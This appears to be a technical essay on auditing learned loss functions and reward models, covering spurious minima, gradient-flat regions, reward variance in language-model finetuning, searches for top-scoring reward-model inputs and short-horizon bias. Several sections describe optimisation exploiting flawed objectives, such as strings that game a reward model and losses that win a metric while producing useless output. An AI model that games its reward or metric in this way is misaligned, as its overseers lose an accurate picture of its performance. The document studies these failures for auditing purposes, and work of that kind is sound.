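The published landscape plot shows the loss as a function of one parameter, ω. As ω varies, the predictions sin(ωx) at the 1,000 points trace a single curve through a 1,000-dimensional space, and the plot shows the loss only along that curve. A model that can produce other shapes would make predictions that are not on it. Convexity in ω also constrains only a weighted sum of the slopes at the 1,000 points, so some individual slopes could still push predictions away from their targets. Since this loss has two inputs, plotting its slope for every combination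 of target and prediction would have been easy. Bechtle and colleagues report no such plot, gradient angles or curvature measurements. For their other tasks, they show learning curves and example trajectories.

Distance from the true frequency ν helped produce the loss, so it can no longer serve as an independent measure in the audit.

The extra information also helped on a harder problem. Bechtle and colleagues trained networks to predict the motor forces a robot arm needs. During meta-training, they supplied the arm's true inertia matrix from a simulator, and the resulting loss gave the best predictions on two simulated arms. Without the matrix, the learned loss did worse than squared error on one arm and matched it on the other.

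Raymond's experiments suggest that gradient measurements from one task may not carry over to another. He learned ML3 losses on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and used them to train classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. ResNet-18 had an error rate of 60.0% with the ML3 loss and 24.7% with cross-entropy. On two of the seven architectures the ML3 loss was slightly better than cross-entropy, so the failure also depends on the model. Raymond did not trace the cause. At the start of training, a classifier gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1 with ten classes but 0.01 with a hundred, so an auditor could look for the cause by measuring the loss network's slope at 0.01, which would take seconds.

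### Searches that stop where the gradient isn't zero

To find spurious minima directly, an auditor might search for points of zero gradient, commonly by minimising ½‖∇L‖², which is zero exactly at stationary points. But the gradient of this quantity is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of L, and it can be zero where ∇L is not, so the search can stop at a point that isn't stationary. This happens where ∇L stays constant, to first order, as one moves along it. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such places gradient-flat. Newton-type methods, which use the Hessian to predict where the gradient will reach zero, can stop there too.

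Their two-dimensional example is

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The slope in x, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3, so the function's only stationary point is its minimum at (−3, 0), where f = 6.25. At (√2, 0) the slope is still 3.34, but the curvature in x, 3x² − 6, is zero. A Newton-type search started on that side can converge there and return a point with f = 47.7 as if it were stationary. Gradient descent would continue past it to the minimum.

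Frye and colleagues then ran a Newton-type search 100 times on the loss of a small network that compresses and reconstructs images of digits. After 500 iterations, 14% of the runs had probably found true stationary points, 28% had stopped in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58% had done neither. One run that ended in a gradient-flat region had a squared gradient length of 0.00002, smaller than any value seen while the network was training, so a loose threshold would have accepted it as a stationary point. These experiments used hand-written losses as functions of network parameters, so the percentages don't transfer to learned losses, but the search can stop in gradient-flat regions there too.

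The auditor can check whether flat curvature has stalled the search by computing H∇L, the product of the loss's Hessian and its gradient, at the end point. If H∇L is close to zero relative to ∇L, the search may have stalled for this reason, and a few ordinary downhill steps will show whether the loss still falls. The problem is extreme for a loss network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged. If its final layer is linear, such a network is piecewise linear in the predictions, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and a method that relies on curvature has none to use.

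### When the reward is accurate and the objective is flat

Training a language model on a reward model produces flat regions in another way. The model samples answers, and training raises the average reward V. Suppose for simplicity that each possible answer y has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p(y). The gradient of V with respect to one score is

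p(y) [r(y) − V],

where r(y) is the reward. If all the likely answers earn nearly the same reward, the bracket is tiny for each of them. A much better answer hardly helps if p(y) is close to zero.

For example, a model might choose among three answers, A, B and C, where C is the best and A the worst. It gives A and B almost equal probability and produces C once in 10,000 attempts. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the largest gradient entry is only about 0.0025. Scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 give the same ranking, but the largest entry is 0.2, 80 times as large.

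Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version for models that write an answer token by token. For rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient for one prompt is at most

6 N G × SD^(2/3).

N is the answer's length in tokens, G bounds how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. The bound doesn't depend on whether V is high or low. Three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark had a considerable number of prompts with poor rewards and almost no spread in reward. Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and these prompts still contribute almost nothing to that gradient. A short phase of training on example answers before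 reward training did help. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reward training to reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. The paper also proves, for a simplified model with a separate parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.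 In this extreme case, the inaccurate reward model leads to faster training because it scores one good answer far above everything else.

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using a separate, high-quality reward model to stand in for the true reward. One of the training rewards was this stand-in with its scores squeezed together, which preserved every ranking but cut the variance to 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, whose variances ran from 0.31 to 0.63. The gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The squeezed reward, which they included to separate the two properties, partly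 explains the negative correlation, and they say that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with progress. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High variance can also make training move quickly in a bad direction. Of four publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B induced the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not increase by as much.

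The measurement takes little compute. The auditor samples perhaps ten answers to each prompt, puts the rewards on a common scale and computes their spread. The result applies only to the model that generated the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can train one starting model well and another very slowly, and which of the four public reward models worked best did depend on the language model being trained.

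### Flat minima and the dispute over why learned losses work

A flat minimum is a region of weight space, the space of a model's parameters, where the loss is low and small changes to the weights raise it only slightly. Many researchers associate flat minima with good performance on new data, but a flat region can stall the training of a model that still performs badly.

*Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (2020) attributes the success of its learned polynomial losses to flat minima. It compares two AllCNN-C image classifiers, one trained on a learned loss and the other on cross-entropy. On a two-dimensional slice of weight space, the classifier trained on the learned loss lies in a flatter and lower basin of error, and the paper concludes that this classifier is more robust and generalises better.

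Raymond repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with losses from his own search, averaging over five runs and plotting along random directions. For AllCNN-C, he also found a flatter landscape than cross-entropy's. For AlexNet, an older architecture, some of the learned losses gave a sharper landscape, but his learned losses still reduced the error rate from 15.4% to 14.4%, so flatness can't be the whole explanation. These plots can also mislead if each model is plotted on its own training loss, because dividing a loss by ten makes its landscape ten times flatter without moving its minima. Plotting the error rate instead avoids this problem.

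Another proposed explanation is that a learned loss acts as a better learning rate, since multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies every gradient descent step by the same constant. Raymond varied the learning rate for cross-entropy and for his learned losses on AllCNN-C. The learned losses had an artificially large lead at low rates and a smaller but consistent lead near the best rate. He suspects that part of the improvement in earlier studies came from this effect. Bechtle and colleagues' regression and digit experiments used a fixed rate of 0.001 for both kinds of loss, so their comparison can't rule out the effect.

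### Updates that are not the gradient of any loss

Some learned systems skip the loss and output the parameter update directly. Such a rule may not descend any loss at all, and then there are no minima to look for. A test from calculus can show this. If an update F(θ) is the gradient of some smooth function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so

∂F₁/∂θ₂ = ∂F₂/∂θ₁,

and likewise for every other pair of parameters. A single inequality rules out a loss.

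Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, apply the test to a hand-written rule in wide use. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The correct gradient of the discounted total uses γ in two places, and many implementations drop one of them. In their example an agent makes two choices in a row and earns 1 only if both are right. It makes them correctly with probabilities σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is the sigmoid. The common update is

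F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂), F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂).

With γ = 0.9 and both parameters at zero, ∂F₁/∂θ₂ is 0.05625 and ∂F₂/∂θ₁ is 0.0625, so no loss has this gradient. The first component belongs to the discounted objective and the second to the undiscounted one. In another example, with γ = 0, the same kind of update moves the agent towards the worst possible policy under both objectives. An October 2026 revision corrects some of the mathematical statements and keeps these counterexamples.

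A learned loss can have the same problem in reinforcement learning. The agent's parameters determine which states it visits, so an update that treats those states as fixed when differentiating the loss omits part of the loss's dependence on the parameters. The average update may then fail the test even though a loss network produced each individual gradient. For a large model, the auditor can pick two random directions v and w and compare v · (Aw) with w · (Av), where A is the matrix of derivatives of F. The auditor can estimate both products by making small changes to the parameters and averaging out the sampling noise.

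A rule that fails the test can still work. Nota and Thomas give the example of temporal-difference learning, a standard way of predicting future reward. Its update is generally not a gradient, but it provably converges to a useful answer under certain conditions. When there is no loss to examine, the auditor has to follow the updates and judge where they lead.

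## Optimising predictions directly against the loss

An auditor can follow the updates of an ordinary loss too, and this takes the least computation when the updates are applied directly to predictions, without a network. The forecasting example used this test on a single prediction. It also works on a network's full set of outputs and is fast enough to screen thousands of losses.

### AutoLoss-Zero's rejection test

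*AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) builds such a test into a search for loss functions. The program assembles formulas at random from 14 operations, such as addition, the logarithm and taking the largest value in a 3×3 block of pixels, and then mutates the formulas that do well. The formulas are for computer vision tasks such as segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a photograph to a class. Networks trained with most random formulas do no better than guessing, but training a network to find this out is slow. For object detection, an unfiltered search tested only about 300 formulas in 48 hours.

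Each candidate loss L therefore has to pass a test before any network trains on it:

1. The program draws five random examples from the training data and runs them through a randomly initialised network. It saves each prediction ŷ_b with the correct answer y_b.
2. It sets the network aside and runs 500 steps of gradient descent on L, adjusting the saved predictions directly. Call the results ŷ_b*.
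3. It computes the average gain in the task metric ξ, which is g(L) = (1/5) Σ_b [ξ(ŷ_b*, y_b) − ξ(ŷ_b, y_b)].
4. If g(L) is below 0.6, it rejects the loss and generates another.

The metrics run from 0 to 1, so to pass the test, a loss has to turn a random network's output into fairly good predictions. One graphics processor can test 500 to 1,000 losses a minute. With the test, the object-detection search examined about 210,000 formulas in 48 hours, compared with 300 without it. If training still took most of that time, only about one formula in 700 was used to train a network. Without the test, the same search found no loss with a score above zero in a reasonable time.

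The score depends on the step size as well as on the loss. Li and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.001 with momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over nine-tenths of the previous one. Under a constant slope s, 500 such steps move a prediction by about 4.9s. Multiplying a good loss by 0.01 makes the predictions move only a hundredth as far, so the test might reject it. Losing a few good formulas this way is acceptable in a search, but an auditor judging one particular loss should repeat the test at several learning rates.

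The starting predictions matter even more. The forecasting loss would pass easily on data from the mild island, where no error starts near the loss's second minimum. Outputs of an untrained network have a similar limitation because they are rarely both wrong and very confident, but an auditor can add confidently wrong predictions by hand. For tasks with several outputs, such as the class and position of an object, Li and colleagues also test the loss for each output with the others set to the correct answer. This test would miss a fault that appears only when two outputs are wrong together.

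### Checking for duplicates and wrong signs

Many different formulas train a model in the same way. Adding a constant to a loss, for example, doesn't change its gradient. To avoid training with equivalent losses twice, Li and colleagues compute the length of the gradient with respect to the predictions, ‖∂L/∂ŷ_b‖, for each of the five examples. If these lengths match to two significant digits for two losses on all five examples, the program treats the losses as equivalent and reuses the earlier score. This raised the number of formulas examined in 48 hours to about 320,000.

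The check saves time, but it can't establish that two losses are the same, because it ignores the gradient's direction and covers only five examples. At errors of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, the forecasting loss has slopes of 0.1996 and 0.397, which round to squared error's 0.20 and 0.40. If all five examples had errors like these, a search that had already scored squared error would give the forecasting loss the same score without training a model on it.

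*AutoLossGen* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) compares the gradients themselves instead of their lengths, and also checks the sign of the slope. It searches for losses for recommender systems, which predict whether a user will like an item. The program simulates 2,000 pairs of a prediction between 0 and 1 and a label of 0 or 1, and discards any loss whose slope would push even one prediction away from its label. Such a loss handles one prediction at a time, so if the sign is correct over the whole range, small downhill steps can't lead to the wrong end from any starting point. However, a slope of exactly zero passes, so the check can miss flat regions. In a loss that combines neighbouring pixels, the right move for one prediction depends on the others, so the check isn't enough and the auditor has to run the optimisation.

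### When the loss serves the wrong metric

The rejection test can't show that the task metric itself is a poor target. Li and colleagues ran separate searches for several segmentation metrics, using small images and short training runs. They then trained a larger network for ten times as many passes through the data and scored it on all the metrics.

For each class, mean region overlap divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree by the area that either covers, then averages the results over the classes. Global accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Boundary F1 measures only how well the outlines match.

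| Loss used for retraining | Mean region overlap | Global accuracy | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.7 | 95.2 | 65.3 |
| Searched for mean region overlap | 80.7 | 95.7 | 66.0 |
| Searched for mean class accuracy | 75.3 | 93.7 | 44.1 |
| Searched for boundary F1 | 6.0 | 73.8 | 79.8 |

The search that produced the loss in the last row targeted boundary F1, and the loss beat cross-entropy by 14.5 points on that metric, but the resulting network is useless for labelling regions. Judging by its other scores, the network probably labels almost everything as background apart from thin strips near the outlines. The dataset has 20 kinds of object plus background. If background covered 73.8% of the pixels, a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a global accuracy of 73.8 and a mean region overlap of 3.5. It would score 54.5 on region overlap weighted by each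 class's share of the pixels, and the retrained network scored 54.6.

Part of the problem comes from the training data, not the formula. For the boundary metrics, Li and colleagues used precomputed outlines as the correct answers, so the network wasn't trained to fill in the regions. But the formula also has a weak term, a form of cross-entropy that uses the largest predicted probability in each 3×3 block. A single pixel with a high probability can therefore satisfy the term for all nine positions around it.

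The failure occurred with more than one network and dataset. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the same loss gave a boundary F1 of 77.7 and a mean region overlap of 9.3, compared with 62.2 and 80.0 for cross-entropy. An auditor could have caught this before the retraining by computing g(L) a second time with mean region overlap in place of ξ. The optimised predictions already exist, so the extra score takes almost no computation.

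Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a network can train on the loss, either. Li and colleagues added a rule that stops a training run if the loss becomes infinite or undefined within the first 20 updates. With this rule, the search examined about 1.5 million formulas in 48 hours, up from 320,000. This implies that roughly four-fifths of the search time had gone to losses that passed the test on fixed predictions but broke down almost immediately in a real network.

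### Making two measures disagree

Image-quality researchers were optimising images against their measures well before anyone searched for losses automatically. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed a way to compare two measures without collecting human ratings of a large set of images. A computer synthesises one image that maximises the first measure and another that minimises it, while holding the second measure fixed, then repeats the process with the measures swapped.

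*09 Original MAD*, part of the documentation for the software library plenoptic, describes the result for squared error and SSIM, a hand-written measure of structural similarity. The procedure starts from a photograph with added noise. It synthesises two images with the same squared error as the noisy photograph but the best and worst SSIM, and two with the same SSIM but the best and worst squared error. If two images score the same on a measure but look very different in quality, the measure leaves out something that matters to people.

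The same idea works for a learned loss and a trusted objective with gradients g_L and g_T. The direction

g_L − [(g_L · g_T)/‖g_T‖²] g_T

is what remains of g_L after removing the part that lies along g_T. A small step along it changes the learned loss and leaves the trusted objective nearly constant. The invented loss on two predictions, which has a spurious minimum at errors of (2, 2), shows what this can find. Among all pairs of errors with a squared error of 8, that loss ranges from 8, when one of the errors is zero, down to 0 at (2, 2). Predictions that are equally wrong get the worst and the best scores on that contour.

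The comparison can be useful even if neither measure is right, because a person makes the final judgement and has to look at only a few images. The two measures do have to disagree somewhere, because nothing guides the search towards a flaw they share.

### Recovering a known image

*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) covers 17 measures of the distance between an original image and an altered one. Some are hand-written and others are neural networks with learned parameters. For each measure D, Ding and colleagues fixed an original image x and adjusted the pixels of a second image y to minimise D(x, y), starting once from pure noise and once from a JPEG-compressed copy of x. The correct answer is known in advance to be x, so a sound measure should lead back to it from both starting points.

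The score improved greatly under every measure. MS-SSIM, PAMSE, NLPD and DISTS were among the measures that recovered the original image. (The same four researchers had designed DISTS.) Many of the others produced images with severe distortions characteristic of the measure, and some of these images looked worse than the starting JPEG copy. Starting from the JPEG copy generally preserved more of the picture than starting from noise, because the copy already had roughly the right brightness in each area.

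Ding and colleagues attribute some of the failures to measures that discard information. GTI-CNN, a learned network, reduces each image in four stages before comparing them, and many different images end up with the same reduced description. Once y matches x in that description, the distance can't fall further, however bad y looks. The same applies to two other learned networks, DeepIQA and PieAPP. In other cases, the search stopped in a local minimum, where the distance was still above D(x, x).

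GMSD, a hand-written measure, has a false optimum visible in its definition. It computes how similar the edges of two images are at each point, then uses the standard deviation of those similarities as the distance. An image distorted equally at every point therefore gets a distance of zero, the best possible score.

### Searching the inputs of a reward model

With text, unlike images, an auditor can try every possible short answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten leading open reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. There were about 256,000 tokens for the reward models built on Google's Gemma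 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This search doesn't depend on a starting point and can't get stuck, so it is certain to find the one-token answer that each model scores highest.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The top answers for the one built on Gemma included "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code in most of the bottom places, but it gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data, and that a reward model therefore learns to score the names themselves as harmful.

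The researchers compared the scores with people's choices on EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the users was 0.29, which means they ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way, when chance would give 50%. "Black people" ranked about 200th with the users and about 6,600th on average with the reward models, out of more than 7,000 items. One reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement was likely because the users weren't a representative sample and saw pictures. But the reward models also disagreed with one another on more than a fifth of pairs, so they can't all be accurate measures of the same preferences.

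There are too many longer answers to try them all, since Gemma's vocabulary already allows about 66 billion two-token answers. To search them, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses the gradient to propose token swaps and keeps the number of tokens fixed. On the small Gemma-based model, the best three-token answer it found was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. For a question about the worst thing ever, one search found a string that ended "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.5. Many of the top-scoring strings were ungrammatical.

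*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the single-token search to 54 prompts and investigated the source of the differences. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than did those built on Gemma, which favoured words about love and relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on human preferences. The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. This suggests that where the preference data provides little information, a reward model's scores partly reflect the language model it started from.

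### Whether a trained model could get there

The main objection to all these searches is that they may find points no trained model would ever produce. Ding and colleagues object that maximum differentiation can produce images too unnatural to have much practical importance. A network's outputs depend on its architecture, data and starting point, while a free search can set every pixel or token independently. For example, a language model trained on a reward model might never write the ungrammatical strings that score highest.

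There is evidence that real networks reach some of the faults in image measures. Ding and colleagues used each of 11 measures to train networks for four tasks, such as removing noise and sharpening blurred photographs. Each network first learned from ordinary absolute error, which should have kept it close to sensible images. Even so, networks trained on FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ripples around edges, those trained on the Most Apparent Distortion measure scattered white dots over the picture, and those trained on VIF exaggerated the contrast. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a measure scored better on it than the networks trained on the other ten, so the fault lay in the measures rather than the optimisation.

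The usual validation, correlation with human ratings, would not have predicted this. On a standard set of distorted images, VSI had the highest correlation, at 0.89, while LPIPS was near the bottom at 0.67. Yet when 25 people compared the trained networks' outputs, LPIPS was one of the two best measures in three of the four tasks. The ratings cover only distortions chosen in advance, and optimising against a measure can produce others.

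The experiment doesn't show how often a free search raises a false alarm, because Ding and colleagues dropped the measures that did worst in the recovery test, including GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP, and trained no networks on them. A good result in the recovery test didn't guarantee good training results either. Optimising MS-SSIM recovers the original image, but the networks trained on it often blurred fine detail, and people did not significantly prefer their outputs to those of networks trained on absolute error in any task. A network that sharpens a blurred photograph can't recover detail that is gone, so it never reaches the optimum that the test checks, and its results depend on how the measure ranks imperfect images.

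One response to the objection is to restrict the search to plausible outputs. *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (2024) searches among the internal codes of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead of among pixels. It reports that current quality measures that need no original image can then be used to improve a picture. Such a search finds fewer strange images, but its result depends on the generator, and a model without that restriction could still produce the images the search excluded.

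Another response is to weight each finding by its probability. Christian, Thompson and colleagues faced this problem when they compared two language models by the ratio of the probabilities p and q that the models give a token. The largest ratios belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the average probability:

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

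A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. One that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log ratio of 1.6 and a weighted score of 0.48.

Weighting by today's probabilities can hide what stronger optimisation would bring out. In theory, training on a reward r with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

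π_start(y) e^(λ r(y)),

where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to write the asterisks and "LIFE" than to write "LOVE". The difference in reward is 4.88. With λ = 1, the strange answer is still about 7,600 times less likely after training. The two become equally likely at λ = 2.8, and at λ = 5 the strange answer is about 40,000 times more likely. Whether it is reachable depends on the penalty, which someone may change long after the audit.

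A free search is valuable because it can establish limits on what any optimiser could do. Every output of a network is a point in prediction space. If no prediction with a loss below 0.01 scores badly on the independent measure, no model that gets every prediction below 0.01 can score badly either, however large it is or long it trains. The forecasting loss fails this condition at its second minimum.

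The argument holds only if the search is complete. For one-token answers to a single question, the auditor can search completely by scoring every token. A gradient search can prove that a bad point exists by finding it, but it can also miss bad points because of where it started. If only a gradient search is possible, the auditor can start with a tight restriction on the outputs, loosen it in stages and record how loose it is when the first bad result appears. Developers can then compare that level with the penalty and amount of training they plan to use.

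## Training fresh models for longer than the loss was learned on

An auditor also needs to train fresh models, because a search over free predictions can find faults that no network would reach. The outer loop has already tried the loss up to the training horizon, so the auditor learns most by training the models past it.

### Evolved Policy Gradients

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG), Houthooft and colleagues (2018) learned losses for training simulated robots. A robot's policy is the network that chooses its actions. PPO and similar methods train a policy with a hand-written loss that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. EPG replaces this loss with a neural network that scores the robot's recent experience.

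The loss network reads a buffer of the last 512 or 1,024 time steps. Each entry holds the robot's state, its action, the policy's output and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. Convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns at every point in time, condense the buffer into a short summary. A small layer combines the summary with the data from one time step and outputs the loss for that step. The network also has a memory of 32 units, which gradient descent updates along with the policy, so the loss can use information from before the buffer starts.

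The outer loop uses an evolution strategy, which needs no gradient of the final result. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws 64 random vectors ε_v and forms 64 variants of the loss, with parameters φ + σε_v, where σ sets the size of the change.
2. It gives each variant to four workers. Each worker draws a random environment and trains a new policy, with random starting weights, up to the training horizon.
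3. Each worker tries out its finished policy three times and records the average total reward, called the return. The score F_v is the mean over the variant's four workers.
4. The program moves φ towards the variants that scored well: φ_new = φ + (η/64σ) Σ_v F_v ε_v.

The actual code uses the ranks of the scores instead of their values. Houthooft and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds, shifting the weight from a standard hand-written loss to the learned loss over the first 500. Because the program doesn't differentiate through the training, the horizon can be much longer than ML3's single update. In these experiments, it ranged from 128 to 512 policy updates.

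In four of the seven families of environments, the loss network never received the reward. Reward affected φ only through F_v, and once φ was fixed, new policies trained on states and actions alone. They still learned faster and reached higher returns than policies trained with PPO, which received rewards. However, Houthooft and colleagues tuned PPO only moderately, and they note that methods like PPO struggle with the small batches used here. Some tasks, such as whether a robot should hop forwards or backwards, can't be inferred from the states, so for those the researchers added the reward to the loss network's inputs.

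The learned losses were far from copies of PPO, since the rank correlation between their gradients and PPO's was only about 0.5. PPO's performance in long training runs is therefore little evidence of how the learned losses would perform in them. A loss that doesn't receive the reward as an input also can't respond directly when the reward starts to fall.

### What happened after update 128

RandomHopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose gravity, friction, body mass and limb thickness vary from one environment to the next. While the outer loop was learning the loss, each policy received 128 updates. Houthooft and colleagues then used the finished loss to train new policies for 1,536 updates, 12 times as long. Performance declined after the first 128 updates and eventually crashed.

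The outer loop could not have selected against this, because F_v depends on the policy after update 128. A loss that ruins the policy at update 200 can score as well as one that keeps improving it.

To remove the crash, Houthooft and colleagues started inner loops from policies saved in earlier rounds instead of random ones. A saved policy may itself have started from an older one, so some policies could accumulate far more than 128 updates. The outer loop scored the loss on these policies too. With a loss learned this way, policies kept improving past the horizon.

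The repair suggests that the original loss failed because it was never evaluated on well-trained policies in the outer loop. But it doesn't show how the loss failed, because changing the outer loop produced a different loss. The policies may have found behaviour that lowered the original loss but earned little reward, which would be an exploitable minimum. Or the updates may have become unstable. Houthooft and colleagues don't report whether the learned loss was still falling when performance collapsed. They did measure how much each update changed a RandomHopper policy within the horizon. Most changes were small, but there were occasional sudden spikes, so instability is a real possibility.

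### Other networks and the opposite direction

Houthooft and colleagues learned a loss for RandomWalker, a two-legged robot, by training policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. They then used the loss to train policies with other numbers of layers and units and other activation functions. These policies did worse than the original kind but still learned to walk to some extent.

They also tested a four-legged robot, the ant, on goals to its left, after the outer loop had used only goals to its right. Policies trained from scratch on the learned loss quickly reached the new goals. Two other meta-learning methods did worse. RL², which learns a policy that adapts through its internal memory, kept walking the wrong way, though more slowly. MAML, which learns a good starting point for a policy, also went the wrong way after one gradient update. With ten updates it did better than RL² but learned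 far more slowly than EPG.

This test was easier than it sounds, because the loss received information about the goal as an input and walking left is close to a mirror image of walking right. The paper's appendix also describes the ant's initial rotation as random. If that was also true in this experiment, the ant had already learned to walk in many directions relative to its own body. Houthooft and colleagues say that a loss learned for the ant would be unlikely to work on a very different task, such as the video game Space Invaders.

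### Why a short horizon can select the wrong loss

A learned loss can give better results than a standard loss at the training length it was learned on but worse results in longer runs, even if training never suddenly fails. Suppose a prediction starts 3 degrees too high and gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.05. Under squared error, r², each update multiplies the error by 0.9. A hypothetical learned loss, 2(r − 0.3)², is twice as steep, but its minimum is at an error of 0.3 degrees instead of zero. Each update multiplies the distance from 0.3 by 0.8.

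| Updates | Error when trained on r² | Error when trained on 2(r − 0.3)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 21 | 0.328 | 0.325 |
| 22 | 0.295 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.300 |

An outer loop choosing between these two losses would pick the learned one at any horizon up to 21 updates, and squared error at any longer horizon. The learned loss has a spurious minimum at 0.3, and every run that is long enough ends there.

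Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, gave the name short-horizon bias to this preference for quick gains over long-run performance. They studied learning rates, not learned losses. In their simplest model, the loss is

½ Σ_i h_i (θ_i − c_i)²,

where h_i is the curvature in direction i, and the target c_i changes at random with every update. In steep directions, this noise throws the parameter about, and cutting the learning rate calms it at once. In shallow directions, the parameter has a long way to go and needs many large steps. An outer loop that looks only a little way ahead therefore cuts the learning rate too soon.

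Wu and colleagues compared three schedules on a version with 1,000 directions. The schedule they optimised for the result after 250 updates ended with an expected loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which used the best learning rate and momentum for the next update alone, ended at 63.86. Even fixed settings did better, at 42.19.

When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the greedy schedule was as good as the optimised one. The forecasting example has no noise either, but selecting over the short horizon still gives the wrong loss. A learning rate only rescales the gradient, but a learned loss can also move the minimum, which gives it an additional way to do well early in training and fail later.

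The bias also appeared in a real network. Wu and colleagues tuned learning-rate schedules for a digit classifier over horizons of 100 to 20,000 updates, then trained the classifier with each schedule for 20,000 updates. The schedule tuned over 100 updates led to a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the one tuned over 20,000. The error rates differed much less.

They also warn against relying on a weak outer loop to hide the problem, because a better search will find the most short-sighted settings, which a poor one may have missed by luck. A loss from an improved search therefore needs a new long-run test, even if an earlier loss with the same horizon passed.

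### Update rules have the same problem

Wu and colleagues expect short horizons to affect learned optimisers too, which are update rules rather than losses. They expect this even when the optimiser has no explicit learning rate, because its rule can contain a hidden schedule. For example, the hand-written optimiser Adagrad divides each step by a quantity that grows as squared gradients accumulate, so its steps shrink over time.

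If a learned optimiser fails past the horizon it was trained on while using an ordinary loss, the cause can't be an exploitable minimum in a learned loss. So a late failure alone doesn't show that a learned loss has an exploitable minimum.

The reinforcement-learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery. Success in new environments doesn't guarantee success in longer training runs, though. EPG coped with goals in a new direction, but its RandomHopper loss failed even in the family of environments it was learned on, because training went on for longer.

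### How large is the bias?

The same four researchers have described short-horizon bias as minimal in one paper and severe in another.

*Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced EvoMAL, the search behind the readable formulas in Raymond's thesis. EvoMAL trains a model on each candidate loss for 500 updates before scoring it. The paper reports that preliminary experiments showed "minimal short-horizon bias". It also cites an experiment in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, which learned polynomial losses for classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The standard search in that experiment scored each candidate after 2,000 updates, a tenth of a full run, and models fully trained on its best loss reached 99.51% accuracy. When the search scored candidates after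 only 200 updates, accuracy was still 99.46%, though results varied about three times as much between runs. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the shorter search led to 54 mistakes, compared with 49 for the standard search and 101 for cross-entropy.

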